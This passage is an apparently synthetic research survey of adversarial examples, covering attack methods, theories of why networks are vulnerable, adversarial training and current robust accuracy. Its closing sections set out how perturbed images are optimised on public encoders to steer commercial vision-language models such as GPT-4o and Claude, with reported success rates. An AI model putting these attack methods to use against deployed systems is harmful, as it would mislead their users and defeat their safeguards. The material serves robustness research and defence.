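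With several substitutes, the attacker can maximise the sum of their losses. Directions that help on only one model then partly cancel, while shared directions add up. Experiments by Boytsov and colleagues give some indirect support for this. They used a random ensemble of three networks of different types, each trained on weak adversarial images. PGD used the gradient of one randomly chosen network at each step and left the ensemble with 64% accuracy, but when it attacked each network separately, their average accuracy fell to 30%. AutoAttack, which averaged gradients over the random choices, reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 29%. Averaging seems to find perturbations that work on several models at once, but the experiment did not test them on a network outside the ensemble.

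### Altering the backward pass

An attacker who wants adversarial images to transfer to other models may do better with a deliberately incorrect gradient. In *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Guo, Li and Chen (2020) run the forward pass as usual but treat the slope of some ReLUs as always 1 in the backward pass. They report better transfer than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

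A small example shows how this can happen. For the image (0.1, 0.1, 0.9), the three-pixel network has weighted sums of 0.8 and −0.6, so the second hidden unit is off and the score is 0.8. The true gradient is (1, −2, 1). Linear backpropagation ignores the fact that the unit is off and gives (−1, −3, 2). Now take a second network with the same weights but a bias of 0.7 on the second hidden unit. Its weighted sums are 0.8 and 0.1, so both units are on and the score is 0.7. An attacker who has only the first network and takes a sign step of 0.05 to lower the score gets these results:

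| Gradient computed on the first network | Score on the first network | Score on the second network |
|---|---|---|
| No step | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| True gradient | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Linear backpropagation | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The true gradient works better on the first network, but linear backpropagation works better on the second. Which ReLUs are off depends on the network and the image, so a gradient computed without that information may work better on other networks. These two networks have identical weights, though, while in practice a substitute's weights usually differ from the target's.

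In *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2021) argue that linear backpropagation can also improve white-box attacks. They analyse a network with one hidden layer and random weights, and assume that the attack is trying to match the network's output at an ideal adversarial image x*. Averaged over the random weights, the gradient from linear backpropagation is a multiple of x − x*, so a descent step moves the image straight towards x*. The average true gradient has an extra term that turns it away from this line. They prove that, with sufficiently small steps and the same settings, linear backpropagation brings the image on average at least as close to x* as the true gradient does after any number of steps.

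The result is compatible with the true gradient being optimal for one particular network and a sufficiently small step, because Li and colleagues' theorem is about an average over random networks and the distance to x* after a series of steps. They also note that the altered gradient is longer on average, so it moves the image further with the same step-size setting, which may explain part of its advantage in their analysis.

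## Why small changes are enough, and how training alters that

A small step along the pixel gradient changes the output more than any other step of the same size. In ordinary image networks, the gradient is large enough that a barely visible step can change the answer. Researchers disagree about why. Some attribute it to small effects adding up over many pixels, and others to what networks learn from their training images.

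### Sums over many pixels

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that deep networks are vulnerable because they are highly non-linear. They compared misclassified images to the rational numbers. A number picked at random is almost never rational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that networks are too linear. Take a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have a mean absolute value of m. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by

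ε × m × n.

No pixel changes by more than ε, but the effect on the sum grows with the number of pixels. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.01, the sum moves by 0.08 for a 784-pixel digit and by 15 for a 224 by 224 colour image. If the sum is the difference between two logits, a shift of 15 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by more than 3 million.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on the original digits to 99% after a sign step of 0.25. The model has a linear score and no hidden layers, so the non-linearity of deep networks cannot explain its failure. They argue that deep networks have the same weakness because designers choose nearly linear units, such as ReLUs, to make training easier.

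The success of the fast gradient sign method on deep networks also partly supports this account. A single step caused errors on about two-thirds of ImageNet photographs, whereas a linear model would have failed on nearly all.

### Image size and the length of the gradient

Under the formula ε × m × n, vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of pixels only if m stays the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that typical weights shrink as 1/√n. Programs set the initial weights this way so that a sum has about the same spread however many inputs it has. The effect of a sign step then grows only as √n. A 224 by 224 colour image has 192 times as many values as a 784-pixel digit, so the effect is about 14 times as large.

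They proved that the same holds for deep ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers and standard random weights. The proof uses the sum over paths. Giving each node more inputs creates more paths from the pixels to the output but also shrinks the weights, and the two effects cancel exactly. The L2 norm of a logit's pixel gradient therefore does not depend on the image size or the architecture. Since this fixed length is spread over d pixel values, each derivative is proportional to 1/√d. The L1 norm, which determines the effect of a sign step, is proportional to √d.

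The proof covers only untrained networks without skip connections. To test trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of weights at each size. Accuracy on clean images did not depend on the size, but the L1 norm of the loss's gradient still grew as √d, and larger images were easier to attack.

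Copied pixels add no information, so a network could in principle be equally robust at every image size. If each pixel becomes four copies, the network can give each copy a quarter of the original weight, so that a sign step has the same effect as before. The usual initialization only halves the weights, which doubles the effect, and ordinary training did not correct this. Training on adversarial images removed the dependence on size, but accuracy began to fall at about the point where the dependence disappeared.

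After the training loss had reached its minimum, further training improved test accuracy slightly but made the networks much more vulnerable to adversarial images. The gradients became shorter on the training images and longer on the test images.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject the linear account. They argue that when an image has more pixels, the weighted sum of the image itself also grows, so the perturbation's contribution need not grow relative to it. They trained a linear classifier on images of 3s and 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and again at 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. The perturbations needed to make them misclassify 99% of the digits had L2 norms of 4.6 and 31 respectively, a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

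This seems to contradict the CIFAR-10 experiment, but Tanay and Griffin used a different classifier, a support vector machine, which penalises large weights. This penalty favours spreading the weight evenly over neighbouring pixels, as in the example with four copies. Having more pixels can therefore make a classifier more vulnerable, but whether it does depends on how training sets the weights.

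Tanay and Griffin also constructed two classes for which a linear classifier has no adversarial images. Every picture has random noise in its left half, and its right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier puts no weight on the left half and equal weight on every pixel in the right half. Moving a picture from the black class along the gradient turns its right half grey and then white, so by the time the classifier assigns it to the white class with high confidence, a person would too.

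Even on real digits, the perturbations that fool a linear classifier are easy to see, and they resemble the average 3 minus the average 7. Those that fool GoogLeNet look like fine noise. Tanay and Griffin conclude that we can learn little about deep networks from the linear digit classifiers.

Their own explanation is that real images fill only a thin region of the space of possible images, and a decision boundary can separate the classes within that region while running very close to it. Suppose two numbers x₁ and x₂ describe an image, and x₂ is almost zero in every real image. The scores x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂ then classify real images in practically the same way, with the boundary where the score is zero. But the image (0.5, 0) is 0.5 away from the first boundary and only about 0.05 away from the second, which is tilted along a direction in which real images hardly vary.

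Tanay and Griffin calculated that such a tilt can have little effect on accuracy. In their example, the data follow a bell curve with a million times less variance in one direction than in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the images.

A tilt can also be useful, because a direction of low variance may still contain information about the class. Tanay and Griffin distinguish useful tilts from those that fit accidents in the training data, which a stronger penalty on the weights can prevent. Their mathematics covers only linear classifiers. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), a theoretical paper, raises a difficulty for explanations that place adversarial images outside the region of real ones, citing a 2019 study by Stutz and colleagues that found adversarial images inside that region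 too.

### Features that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many adversarial perturbations change patterns that do help predict the class. It defines a feature as any function that assigns a number to an image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a perturbation within the budget can remove or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training favors features only for their usefulness, so it does not favor an animal's ears over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

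They analyse a case in which each of two classes follows a bell curve. For independent features, the best classifier weights each feature by its class average divided by its variance. Suppose feature A averages 1 in the first class and −1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1, and feature B averages 0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Either feature alone gives an accuracy of 84%. The best classifier uses the score A + 20B and is 92% accurate, but the average image of the first class, (1, 0.05), is only 0.1 from its boundary. If the classifier used A alone, that image would be 1 from the boundary, so fooling the classifier would take a change ten times as large.

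The main experiment tests whether real adversarial perturbations contain such features. For each CIFAR-10 training image, the researchers chose a target class and used an ordinary network's pixel gradients to perturb the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class. They then labelled the image with the target class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

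| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Nearly all the labels in the last two training sets look wrong to a person. With fixed targets, every dog might be labeled "cat", so a network that relied on visible shapes would learn to call dogs cats. The new network still classified 43.7% of real CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in real images.

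In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network had nearly the same values for both. A network trained in the ordinary way on the resulting images had good accuracy on clean images and some resistance to attack, so part of the vulnerability comes from the data.

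This account also explains why adversarial images transfer between networks. Separately trained networks tend to learn the same useful features, so a perturbation that alters those features can fool several of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on perturbed images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial images most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from this training.

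### Features and bugs

Several researchers published criticisms of the main experiment, and Ilyas and colleagues replied. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also contained faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Goh trained a linear classifier using only features that small perturbations provably cannot reverse. With random target classes, it reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so these features explain at least part of the original 63.3%. (Goh compares the figure with 88%, which appears to be the ImageNet result.) With fixed target classes, it reached only 6.81%, below chance. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-target version partly to rule out this problem.

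*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed a similar result without any perturbations. Wallace trained a network for only two passes through CIFAR-10, collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and labeled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these images classified 49.7% of the test images correctly. Wallace argued that this works because the wrong labels contain information about the network that produced them. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this information consists of useful features, as they had claimed. For example, if the first network mislabels a horse on grass as a frog, the second can learn to associate green backgrounds with frogs.

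Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found adversarial images that a new network learns almost nothing from. Each step of the attack changes the pixels to descend the sum of two loss gradients, one for the target class on the network under attack and one for the correct class, averaged over ten other networks. The resulting images fool the first network but not the other ten.

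| Attack on CIFAR-10, L-infinity | Success on the attacked network | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy after training on the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

Nakkiran also built a task that, on any reasonable definition, has no non-robust features. The images are all black or all white with slight noise, and 10% have the wrong label. With pixel values of −1 for black and 1 for white, a simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 was robust after a single pass through the data, but once it had learned almost every training label, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 were enough to make it misclassify nearly all test images.

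Ilyas and colleagues accept these results and say they never claimed that all adversarial images come from useful features. Images that do come from useful features correspond roughly to Tanay and Griffin's tilts that improve accuracy, and the others to tilts that do not. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates the two kinds and calls those that do not use features "adversarial bugs". The fixed-target experiment is good evidence that standard attacks alter useful features, but Nakkiran's images show that removing those features would not eliminate adversarial images.

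### Recent theories and how to test them

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that superposition within the network is a cause of adversarial examples. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. Suppose a layer with two dimensions represents features A, B and C by arrows 120 degrees apart. Measuring along A's arrow gives A − B/2 − C/2. Lowering B and C by 0.1 each raises the reading for A by 0.1, although A has not changed. With thousands of features, the effects of many small overlaps could add up, much as those of many small pixel changes do in the linear account.

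In small artificial models, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that adversarial training changed superposition. For ResNet-18, they report only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. This is weaker evidence of a causal link between superposition and robustness, because training may alter each independently.

*Exponential misalignment* attributes vulnerability to adversarial images to the dimension of what it calls machine perceptual manifolds, roughly the sets of images that a network classifies as the same thing. If such a set extends in far more directions than the human category, a small change can move an image into it without making the image look different to a person. On this theory, a remedy has to reduce the dimension of these sets. The paper acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on an explanation.

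Other theorists have argued that adversarial images are unavoidable in high dimensions. If images are spread widely enough over such a space, most of them lie near any boundary that cuts off a sizeable share of them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that real images are not spread out this way, since neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) extends the geometric argument to targeted attacks, but finds that key assumptions behind it fail in experiments. It concludes that geometry alone may not explain adversarial images.

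The length of the gradient is closely correlated with vulnerability, but we can't use it to tell which theory is right, because a tilted boundary, a heavily weighted non-robust feature and a sum over many pixels all produce long gradients.

Training a new network on the perturbations is more informative. If the perturbations contain useful features, the new network should learn to classify real images and the perturbations should transfer to other networks, but neither should happen if they exploit a network's own errors. Standard PGD passes both tests on CIFAR-10, and Nakkiran's attack fails both. The role of superposition still needs to be tested by changing it directly in a large image network, keeping the training data the same, and measuring robustness.

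### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses attacks to improve the network. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the original images. Adversarial training instead chooses the weights θ to minimise

the average, over the training images, of the largest loss(θ, x + δ, y) for any δ within the budget.

For each batch of images, the program first holds the weights fixed and uses the pixel gradient to find perturbations that raise the loss. It then holds the perturbations fixed and uses the weight gradient to lower the loss on the altered images. Because the weights have changed, the program has to run the attack again for every batch.

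In the three-pixel network, the image (0.5, 0.2, 0.8) has a score of 0.5, and a small sign step of size ε lowers it by 6ε. With a budget of ε = 0.05, adversarial training would compute the loss for a score of 0.5 − 0.05 × 6 = 0.2. Training can raise this worst-case score by increasing the original score or by shrinking the gradient. For a linear classifier, whose gradient is its weights, Goodfellow and colleagues contrast adversarial training with a plain penalty on the L1 norm of the weights, which keeps shrinking them even if every image is already safely classified.

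The extra computation depends on the number of attack steps. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses ten steps for three common training methods, so each update takes eleven backward passes instead of one. By the earlier estimate, a pixel gradient takes as much computation as two forward passes, and an ordinary weight update takes as much as three. Ten attack steps and an update therefore take as much as 23 forward passes, nearly eight times as much as an ordinary update. With one attack step, the increase is about two-thirds, close to the 70% that Nøkland measured.

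Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on a mixture of original digits and digits altered by the sign step. Its error rate on sign-step images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random changes of +ε or −ε to each pixel left the error rate at 86.2%, so the improvement came from the direction of the changes. When the adversarially trained network made an error, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

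A network can learn to resist single-step attacks while remaining vulnerable to longer ones. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* compares ten-step PGD training with N-FGSM, a faster method that adds noise and then takes one gradient step. On CIFAR-100, the two methods gave similar accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 8/255 (23.78% for PGD and 22.68% for N-FGSM). At 32/255, accuracy was 4.13% for PGD and 0% for N-FGSM.

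Adversarial training can also continue for too long. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes a ResNet-18 whose accuracy on adversarial test images rose sharply at epoch 100, when the size of the weight updates was first reduced, and then fell substantially as training continued. Goodfellow and colleagues had dealt with a related problem by ending training when the error on held-out adversarial images no longer improved.

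### Gradient penalties

Another approach is to penalise long pixel gradients directly. Because the worst small perturbation raises the loss by about ε times the dual norm of the gradient, training that gives equal weight to the original image and its adversarial version has a combined loss of about

loss + (ε/2) × (dual norm of the pixel gradient).

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used this argument to connect adversarial training with double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to help networks generalise to new inputs. Double backpropagation corresponds to training with L2 attacks, while training with the sign step corresponds to penalising the gradient's L1 norm.

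To minimise the penalty, a program must compute how the pixel gradient changes when the weights change, so it has to differentiate the backward pass. This is possible because the backward pass is also made of simple steps, which the program can add to the computational graph.

For the function f = w₂w₁x with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 2, the backward pass computes the derivative with respect to x as w₁w₂ = 6. If the penalty is the square of this derivative, or 36, a second backward pass computes the penalty's derivative with respect to w₁ as 2 × 6 × 2 = 24. As a check, raising w₁ to 3.01 raises the penalty to 6.02², or about 36.24, an increase close to the predicted 24 × 0.01 = 0.24.

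The penalty is a single number, so the cheap gradient result applies again, and the second backward pass takes only a small multiple of the computation of the first. The program doesn't have to build the full matrix of second derivatives, but it does have to keep the intermediate values of the first backward pass, which in PyTorch requires `create_graph=True`.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared gradient penalties, single-step adversarial training and seven-step PGD training on CIFAR-10. All three gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. Penalising the gradient's L1 norm also reduced its L2 norm and vice versa, so protection against one type of attack helped against the other. But their test attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, about 1.3 levels on the 8-bit scale. The methods may not be interchangeable at the now usual CIFAR-10 budget of eight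 levels, because the linear approximation is less accurate there.

### Why the gradients of robust networks look like objects

The pixel gradient of an ordinary network looks like noise, while that of an adversarially trained network often shows recognisable outlines of the object. The example with features A and B suggests a reason. The ordinary classifier's gradient, (1, 20), points almost entirely along B, but the line between the two class averages has direction (1, 0.05), almost entirely along A. The cosine of the angle between them is only 0.10.

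Ilyas and colleagues derived how adversarial training with an L2 budget changes the classifier in this model. The trained classifier acts as though every feature had additional variance, which matters most for features that originally had very little. Their formula replaces each variance v with

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4),

where λ becomes smaller as the budget grows. The formula is exact only in the limit of many dimensions, but two features are enough to illustrate it. With λ = 10, the variance of A rises from 1 to 1.19 and that of B from 0.0025 to 0.117. The weights become 0.84 and 0.43:

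| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 20) | (0.84, 0.43) |
| Accuracy | 92% | 85% |
| Distance from the class average to the boundary | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Cosine with the line between the classes | 0.10 | 0.91 |

The same change makes the classifier harder to fool and easier to interpret, but less accurate. A step along the classifier's gradient now moves an image towards the average of the other class.

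*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) offers a similar explanation based on tilted boundaries. A loss gradient is generally perpendicular to the decision boundary. If adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along directions in which images hardly vary, the gradient should stay within the region of real images. The paper presents this as a conjecture, supported by the observation that training with stronger attacks produced adversarial images closer to that region. The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence showed that recognisable gradients do not prove robustness.

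### Current robust accuracy

The best published results are far better than the 44% accuracy under AutoAttack of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 2017. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compares 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model on each dataset under L-infinity attacks:

| Dataset and budget | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary model |
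|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

All three models use MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues that modifies a network after adversarial training. Bunzel published the comparison in July 2026, but its newest models are from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, instead lists a network by Bartoldson and colleagues as first on CIFAR-10, so the top position depends on the version of the leaderboard.

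The most robust models are less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary models, by 5.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. Part of this difference comes from architecture. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary models of the same architecture, the average drop in accuracy was 8.5 points on ImageNet and, for the CIFAR-10 models with an exact match, 7.9 points. These averages include older and weaker models, and the ordinary ImageNet models were trained with an older recipe, so the drop for a newly trained network could be higher or lower.

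Robust training lowers clean accuracy less than it used to. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. A larger gap remains between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack, about 18 points for the best CIFAR-10 model and 17 for the best ImageNet model.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that even after adversarial training, gradients were much longer on test images than on training images. More training data may narrow that gap. They cite a 2018 study in which Schmidt and colleagues attribute such failures to a lack of data, but suggest that new architectures could also help.

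Robustness must reduce accuracy in the example with features A and B, because B contains information that A lacks, but theory does not establish that it always does. In Nakkiran's black and white images, a single classifier is both as accurate as possible and highly robust, but ordinary training for many passes does not find it.

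## Changing outputs other than a class label

A backward pass can start from any single number that a program computes from an image in differentiable steps. In an attack on a classifier, this number is a logit, a difference between logits or a loss. It can also be the value of a hidden unit, the total score of a detector's boxes or the log-probability of a sentence.

If an output consists of many numbers, the attacker first combines them into a single number, or scalar. A detector that scores 3,000 boxes for 21 classes produces 63,000 numbers, but computing the gradient of their sum takes only one backward pass. The choice of scalar also determines what the perturbation does. For a network that estimates a depth map, the distance to every point in a scene, the scalar could be the average estimated distance over the pixels of a parked car. A step along the gradient of that average with respect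 to the image pixels would increase the car's estimated distance.

### Hidden units

In 2009 Dumitru Erhan and colleagues used the pixel gradient to study what individual units in a network respond to. Their method, activation maximisation, changes the pixels by gradient ascent to

maximise h(x), with the L2 norm of x fixed,

where h(x) is the unit's value for the image x. Without a limit on the norm, the value could often grow indefinitely just by scaling the image up. The search has no original photograph to stay close to, so it produces a picture of the unit's preferred pattern instead of an adversarial image.

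In the three-pixel network, the first hidden unit has the weights (1, −2, 1). If we ignore the pixel range, the image of length 1 that activates it most is (0.41, −0.82, 0.41), which is the weights rescaled. For a unit in a deeper layer, the gradient changes with the image, so the search takes many steps. A search for the second hidden unit's best image can't start from (0.1, 0.1, 0.9), because the unit is off there and its pixel gradient is zero. Differentiating the unit's weighted sum before the ReLU avoids this and gives the gradient (2, 1, −1).

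Simonyan and colleagues applied the same idea to whole classes, with a penalty on the image's L2 norm. They maximised the class's logit rather than its softmax probability, because the probability can also rise when the logits of other classes fall. Later methods, known as feature visualisation, usually add penalties or random shifts, since plain gradient ascent tends to fill the image with fine noise.

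The scalar can be a model's prediction of how a living neuron will respond. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2020 experiment in which Yuan and colleagues trained a network to match the responses of face-selective neurons in macaques. They then used the network to alter pictures towards a target category. Both monkeys and people responded as predicted, although the changes were not subtle. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports recent findings that images optimised on adversarially trained networks control neurons more strongly than those optimised on ordinary networks.

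### Detection and segmentation

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, and a detector draws labelled boxes around objects. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, attack both by treating them as many classifications of the same image. They choose a wrong class for each pixel or box and change the image to minimise

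the sum, over all pixels or boxes, of (logit of the correct class − logit of the chosen wrong class).

At each step, the sum includes only the pixels or boxes that the network still classifies correctly.

Detection is harder to attack because the detector chooses its candidate boxes based on the image. A perturbed image can therefore produce new candidates that the attack did not include and that the network still labels correctly. Xie and colleagues attacked a denser set, about 3,000 candidates per image instead of 300, so that most new boxes would lie within a few pixels of an attacked one.

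The table shows results for two networks. The segmentation score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, and the detection score accounts for both missed objects and false boxes.

| Task | Original images | Perturbed images | Perturbation shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 65.49% | 4.09% | 65.47% |
| Detection | 69.14% | 5.92% | 68.68% |

The typical change was less than half an 8-bit step per pixel value. Shuffling the rows and columns of the perturbation keeps its size but destroys its pattern, and the networks then performed almost as well as on the original images.

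These perturbations transferred well only between networks of the same architecture. Those made on a detector based on ZFNet, an early convolutional network, reduced another ZFNet detector's score from 61.07% to 22.15%, but reduced the score of a detector based on the deeper VGG network only from 69.14% to 66.01%. A difference in task mattered less than a difference in architecture, since perturbations made on a VGG segmentation network still reduced a VGG detector's score from 68.88% to 56.33% on a smaller set of images.

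An attacker can also restrict the sum to one kind of object. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) mentions work by Metzen and colleagues that removed pedestrians from a network's segmentation of road scenes.

### Printed objects

A camera sees a solid object from many angles, so one altered photograph is not enough. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, instead optimise the colours on the object's surface. If x is this texture and t(x) a picture of the object from a random viewpoint, they maximise

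the average, over viewpoints t, of log P(target class | t(x)) − λ × (colour difference between the altered and original pictures).

The number λ is the weight of the penalty on visible changes. For a fixed viewpoint and lighting, each pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of texture colours plus a constant, so t(x) = Mx + b for some matrix M and vector b. The backward pass multiplies the picture's adjoints by Mᵀ to get the gradient for the texture. As with random defences, the program averages the gradient over many draws of t. To prepare for real photographs, Athalye and colleagues also included random lighting, camera noise and errors in the printer's colours.

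In simulation, they tried 20 target classes on each of ten objects. An ImageNet classifier gave the target class for 83.4% of random views on average. They then printed two of the objects and took 100 photographs of each:

| Object | Target class | Classified as target | Other wrong class | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

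The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. The test covered only two objects and one classifier, but it shows that the effect can survive printing and changes of viewpoint. A perturbation generally has to be larger to survive more kinds of change.

### From a sentence back to the pixels

A vision-language model takes an image and text, and answers in text. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes the structure most current systems share. An image encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, a small connecting network converts them into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the user's text.

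The language model produces its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. An attacker who wants a particular caption w₁, …, wₙ can maximise its log-probability,

log P(caption) = the sum, over all k, of log P(wₖ | image, prompt, w₁, …, wₖ₋₁).

Since the attacker knows the caption, the program can compute all the terms in a single forward pass. Suppose the caption is "a red car" and its words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. The caption's probability is 0.04 and its log-probability is −3.22. Each term is a cross-entropy with its sign reversed, so its derivative with respect to the word's own logit is one minus the word's probability. The derivatives are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, with the largest for "red", the least likely word.

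The backward pass starts at these logits and goes through every layer of the language model. Attention connects each word of the caption to the image's vectors, so each vector's adjoint sums contributions from the whole caption. The pass then continues through the connecting network and the image encoder, and reaches the pixels through the patch embedding. The prompt stays fixed, so the attacker needs no derivatives for its words.

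Most attacks avoid this long route by targeting the image encoder alone. An encoder can summarise a picture in a single vector, called an embedding, and pictures with similar content tend to have similar embeddings. The attacker picks a target picture and changes the original to maximise

cosine(embedding of x + δ, embedding of the target picture).

The target's embedding stays fixed, so the program computes it only once. If the current embedding is (1, 0) and the target's is (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6, and its gradient with respect to the current embedding is (0, 0.8). This gradient is the part of the target's embedding perpendicular to the current one, because lengthening a vector does not change its angle. The backward pass then uses (0, 0.8) to compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, working back through the encoder.

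This route needs much less computation. Suppose the encoder has 300 million weights and the language model 7 billion, and both process about the same number of tokens. The full route then takes roughly 24 times as much computation per step, and the program also has to store the language model's intermediate values.

An attack that matches embeddings also isn't tied to exact wording or to one question. In the tests reported in *Break the Visual Perception* (2024), attacks on the encoder worked on other tasks, unlike attacks optimised through the whole model, and transferred between models with the same encoder. The target can also be a text embedding, because encoders such as OpenAI's CLIP learn to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. But later papers credit *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) with showing that matching a picture's embedding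 works better.

### Commercial vision-language models

The weights of commercial models are secret, so attackers compute gradients on public encoders and rely on the attack transferring. Jia and colleagues point out that many vision-language models use pretrained encoders such as CLIP and may share their weaknesses. A company's encoder may still differ from every public one, so attackers have to test the finished model to learn whether the attack works.

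Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced a method called M-Attack. At each step it crops a random part of the image, which may be anything from half to all of it, enlarges the crop to full size and moves its embedding towards the target's. It averages the objective over three CLIP encoders. The table gives success rates on 100 images, with L-infinity budgets in levels of the 8-bit scale:

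| Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

Here an attack succeeds if another language model judges the model's description of the altered image to be similar enough to its description of the target picture. The threshold is only 0.3, and a stricter test gives much lower figures. At a budget of 16, GPT-4o's descriptions contained every keyword assigned to the target picture in only 13% of cases, and at least half of them in 54%. The 95% figure therefore means that the description usually moved towards the target, not that it matched in detail. Chance similarity is unlikely to explain the 95%, because the 2023 method of matching whole images succeeded at most 2% of the time in the same test.

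The budget matters too. The usual ImageNet budget for testing robust classifiers is 4 levels, and at that size M-Attack mostly failed.

Li and colleagues also tested models that reason at length before they answer. The attack succeeded 94% of the time on o1, compared with 95% on GPT-4.5, and 35% of the time on Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, compared with 37% without it. They suggest the reasoning happens only in text, after the same image components have processed the altered picture.

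Without cropping, the altered image matched the target most closely on the public encoders but transferred worst. The search had apparently used details specific to those encoders, as an attack on a single substitute classifier can. Using several encoders also helps. In *DarkLLM* (2026), a run of M-Attack with only one encoder succeeded on 65% of images for GPT-4o, 34% for GPT-5-mini and 42% for Gemini 3 Flash.

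*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that M-Attack's gradients at successive steps were almost at right angles, even when the crops overlapped heavily. Shifting the crop slightly changes the contents of every patch in a vision transformer and, through attention, the gradient for all of them. The paper's improved version of the attack averages the gradients of several crops, typically ten, at each step. If the gradients from two single crops have a cosine similarity of 0.025 and the differences between crops are independent, the averages of two sets of ten have a cosine similarity of about 0.20. Zhao and colleagues measured a similar rise, from near zero to around 0.2, although their method has other changes that may contribute.

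They report these success rates on recent models:

| Model | M-Attack | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% |

Newer models are not reliably harder to fool. M-Attack did worse on the recent OpenAI models than on GPT-4o, but much better on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude 3.5. The two studies used different test settings, which may partly explain these results.

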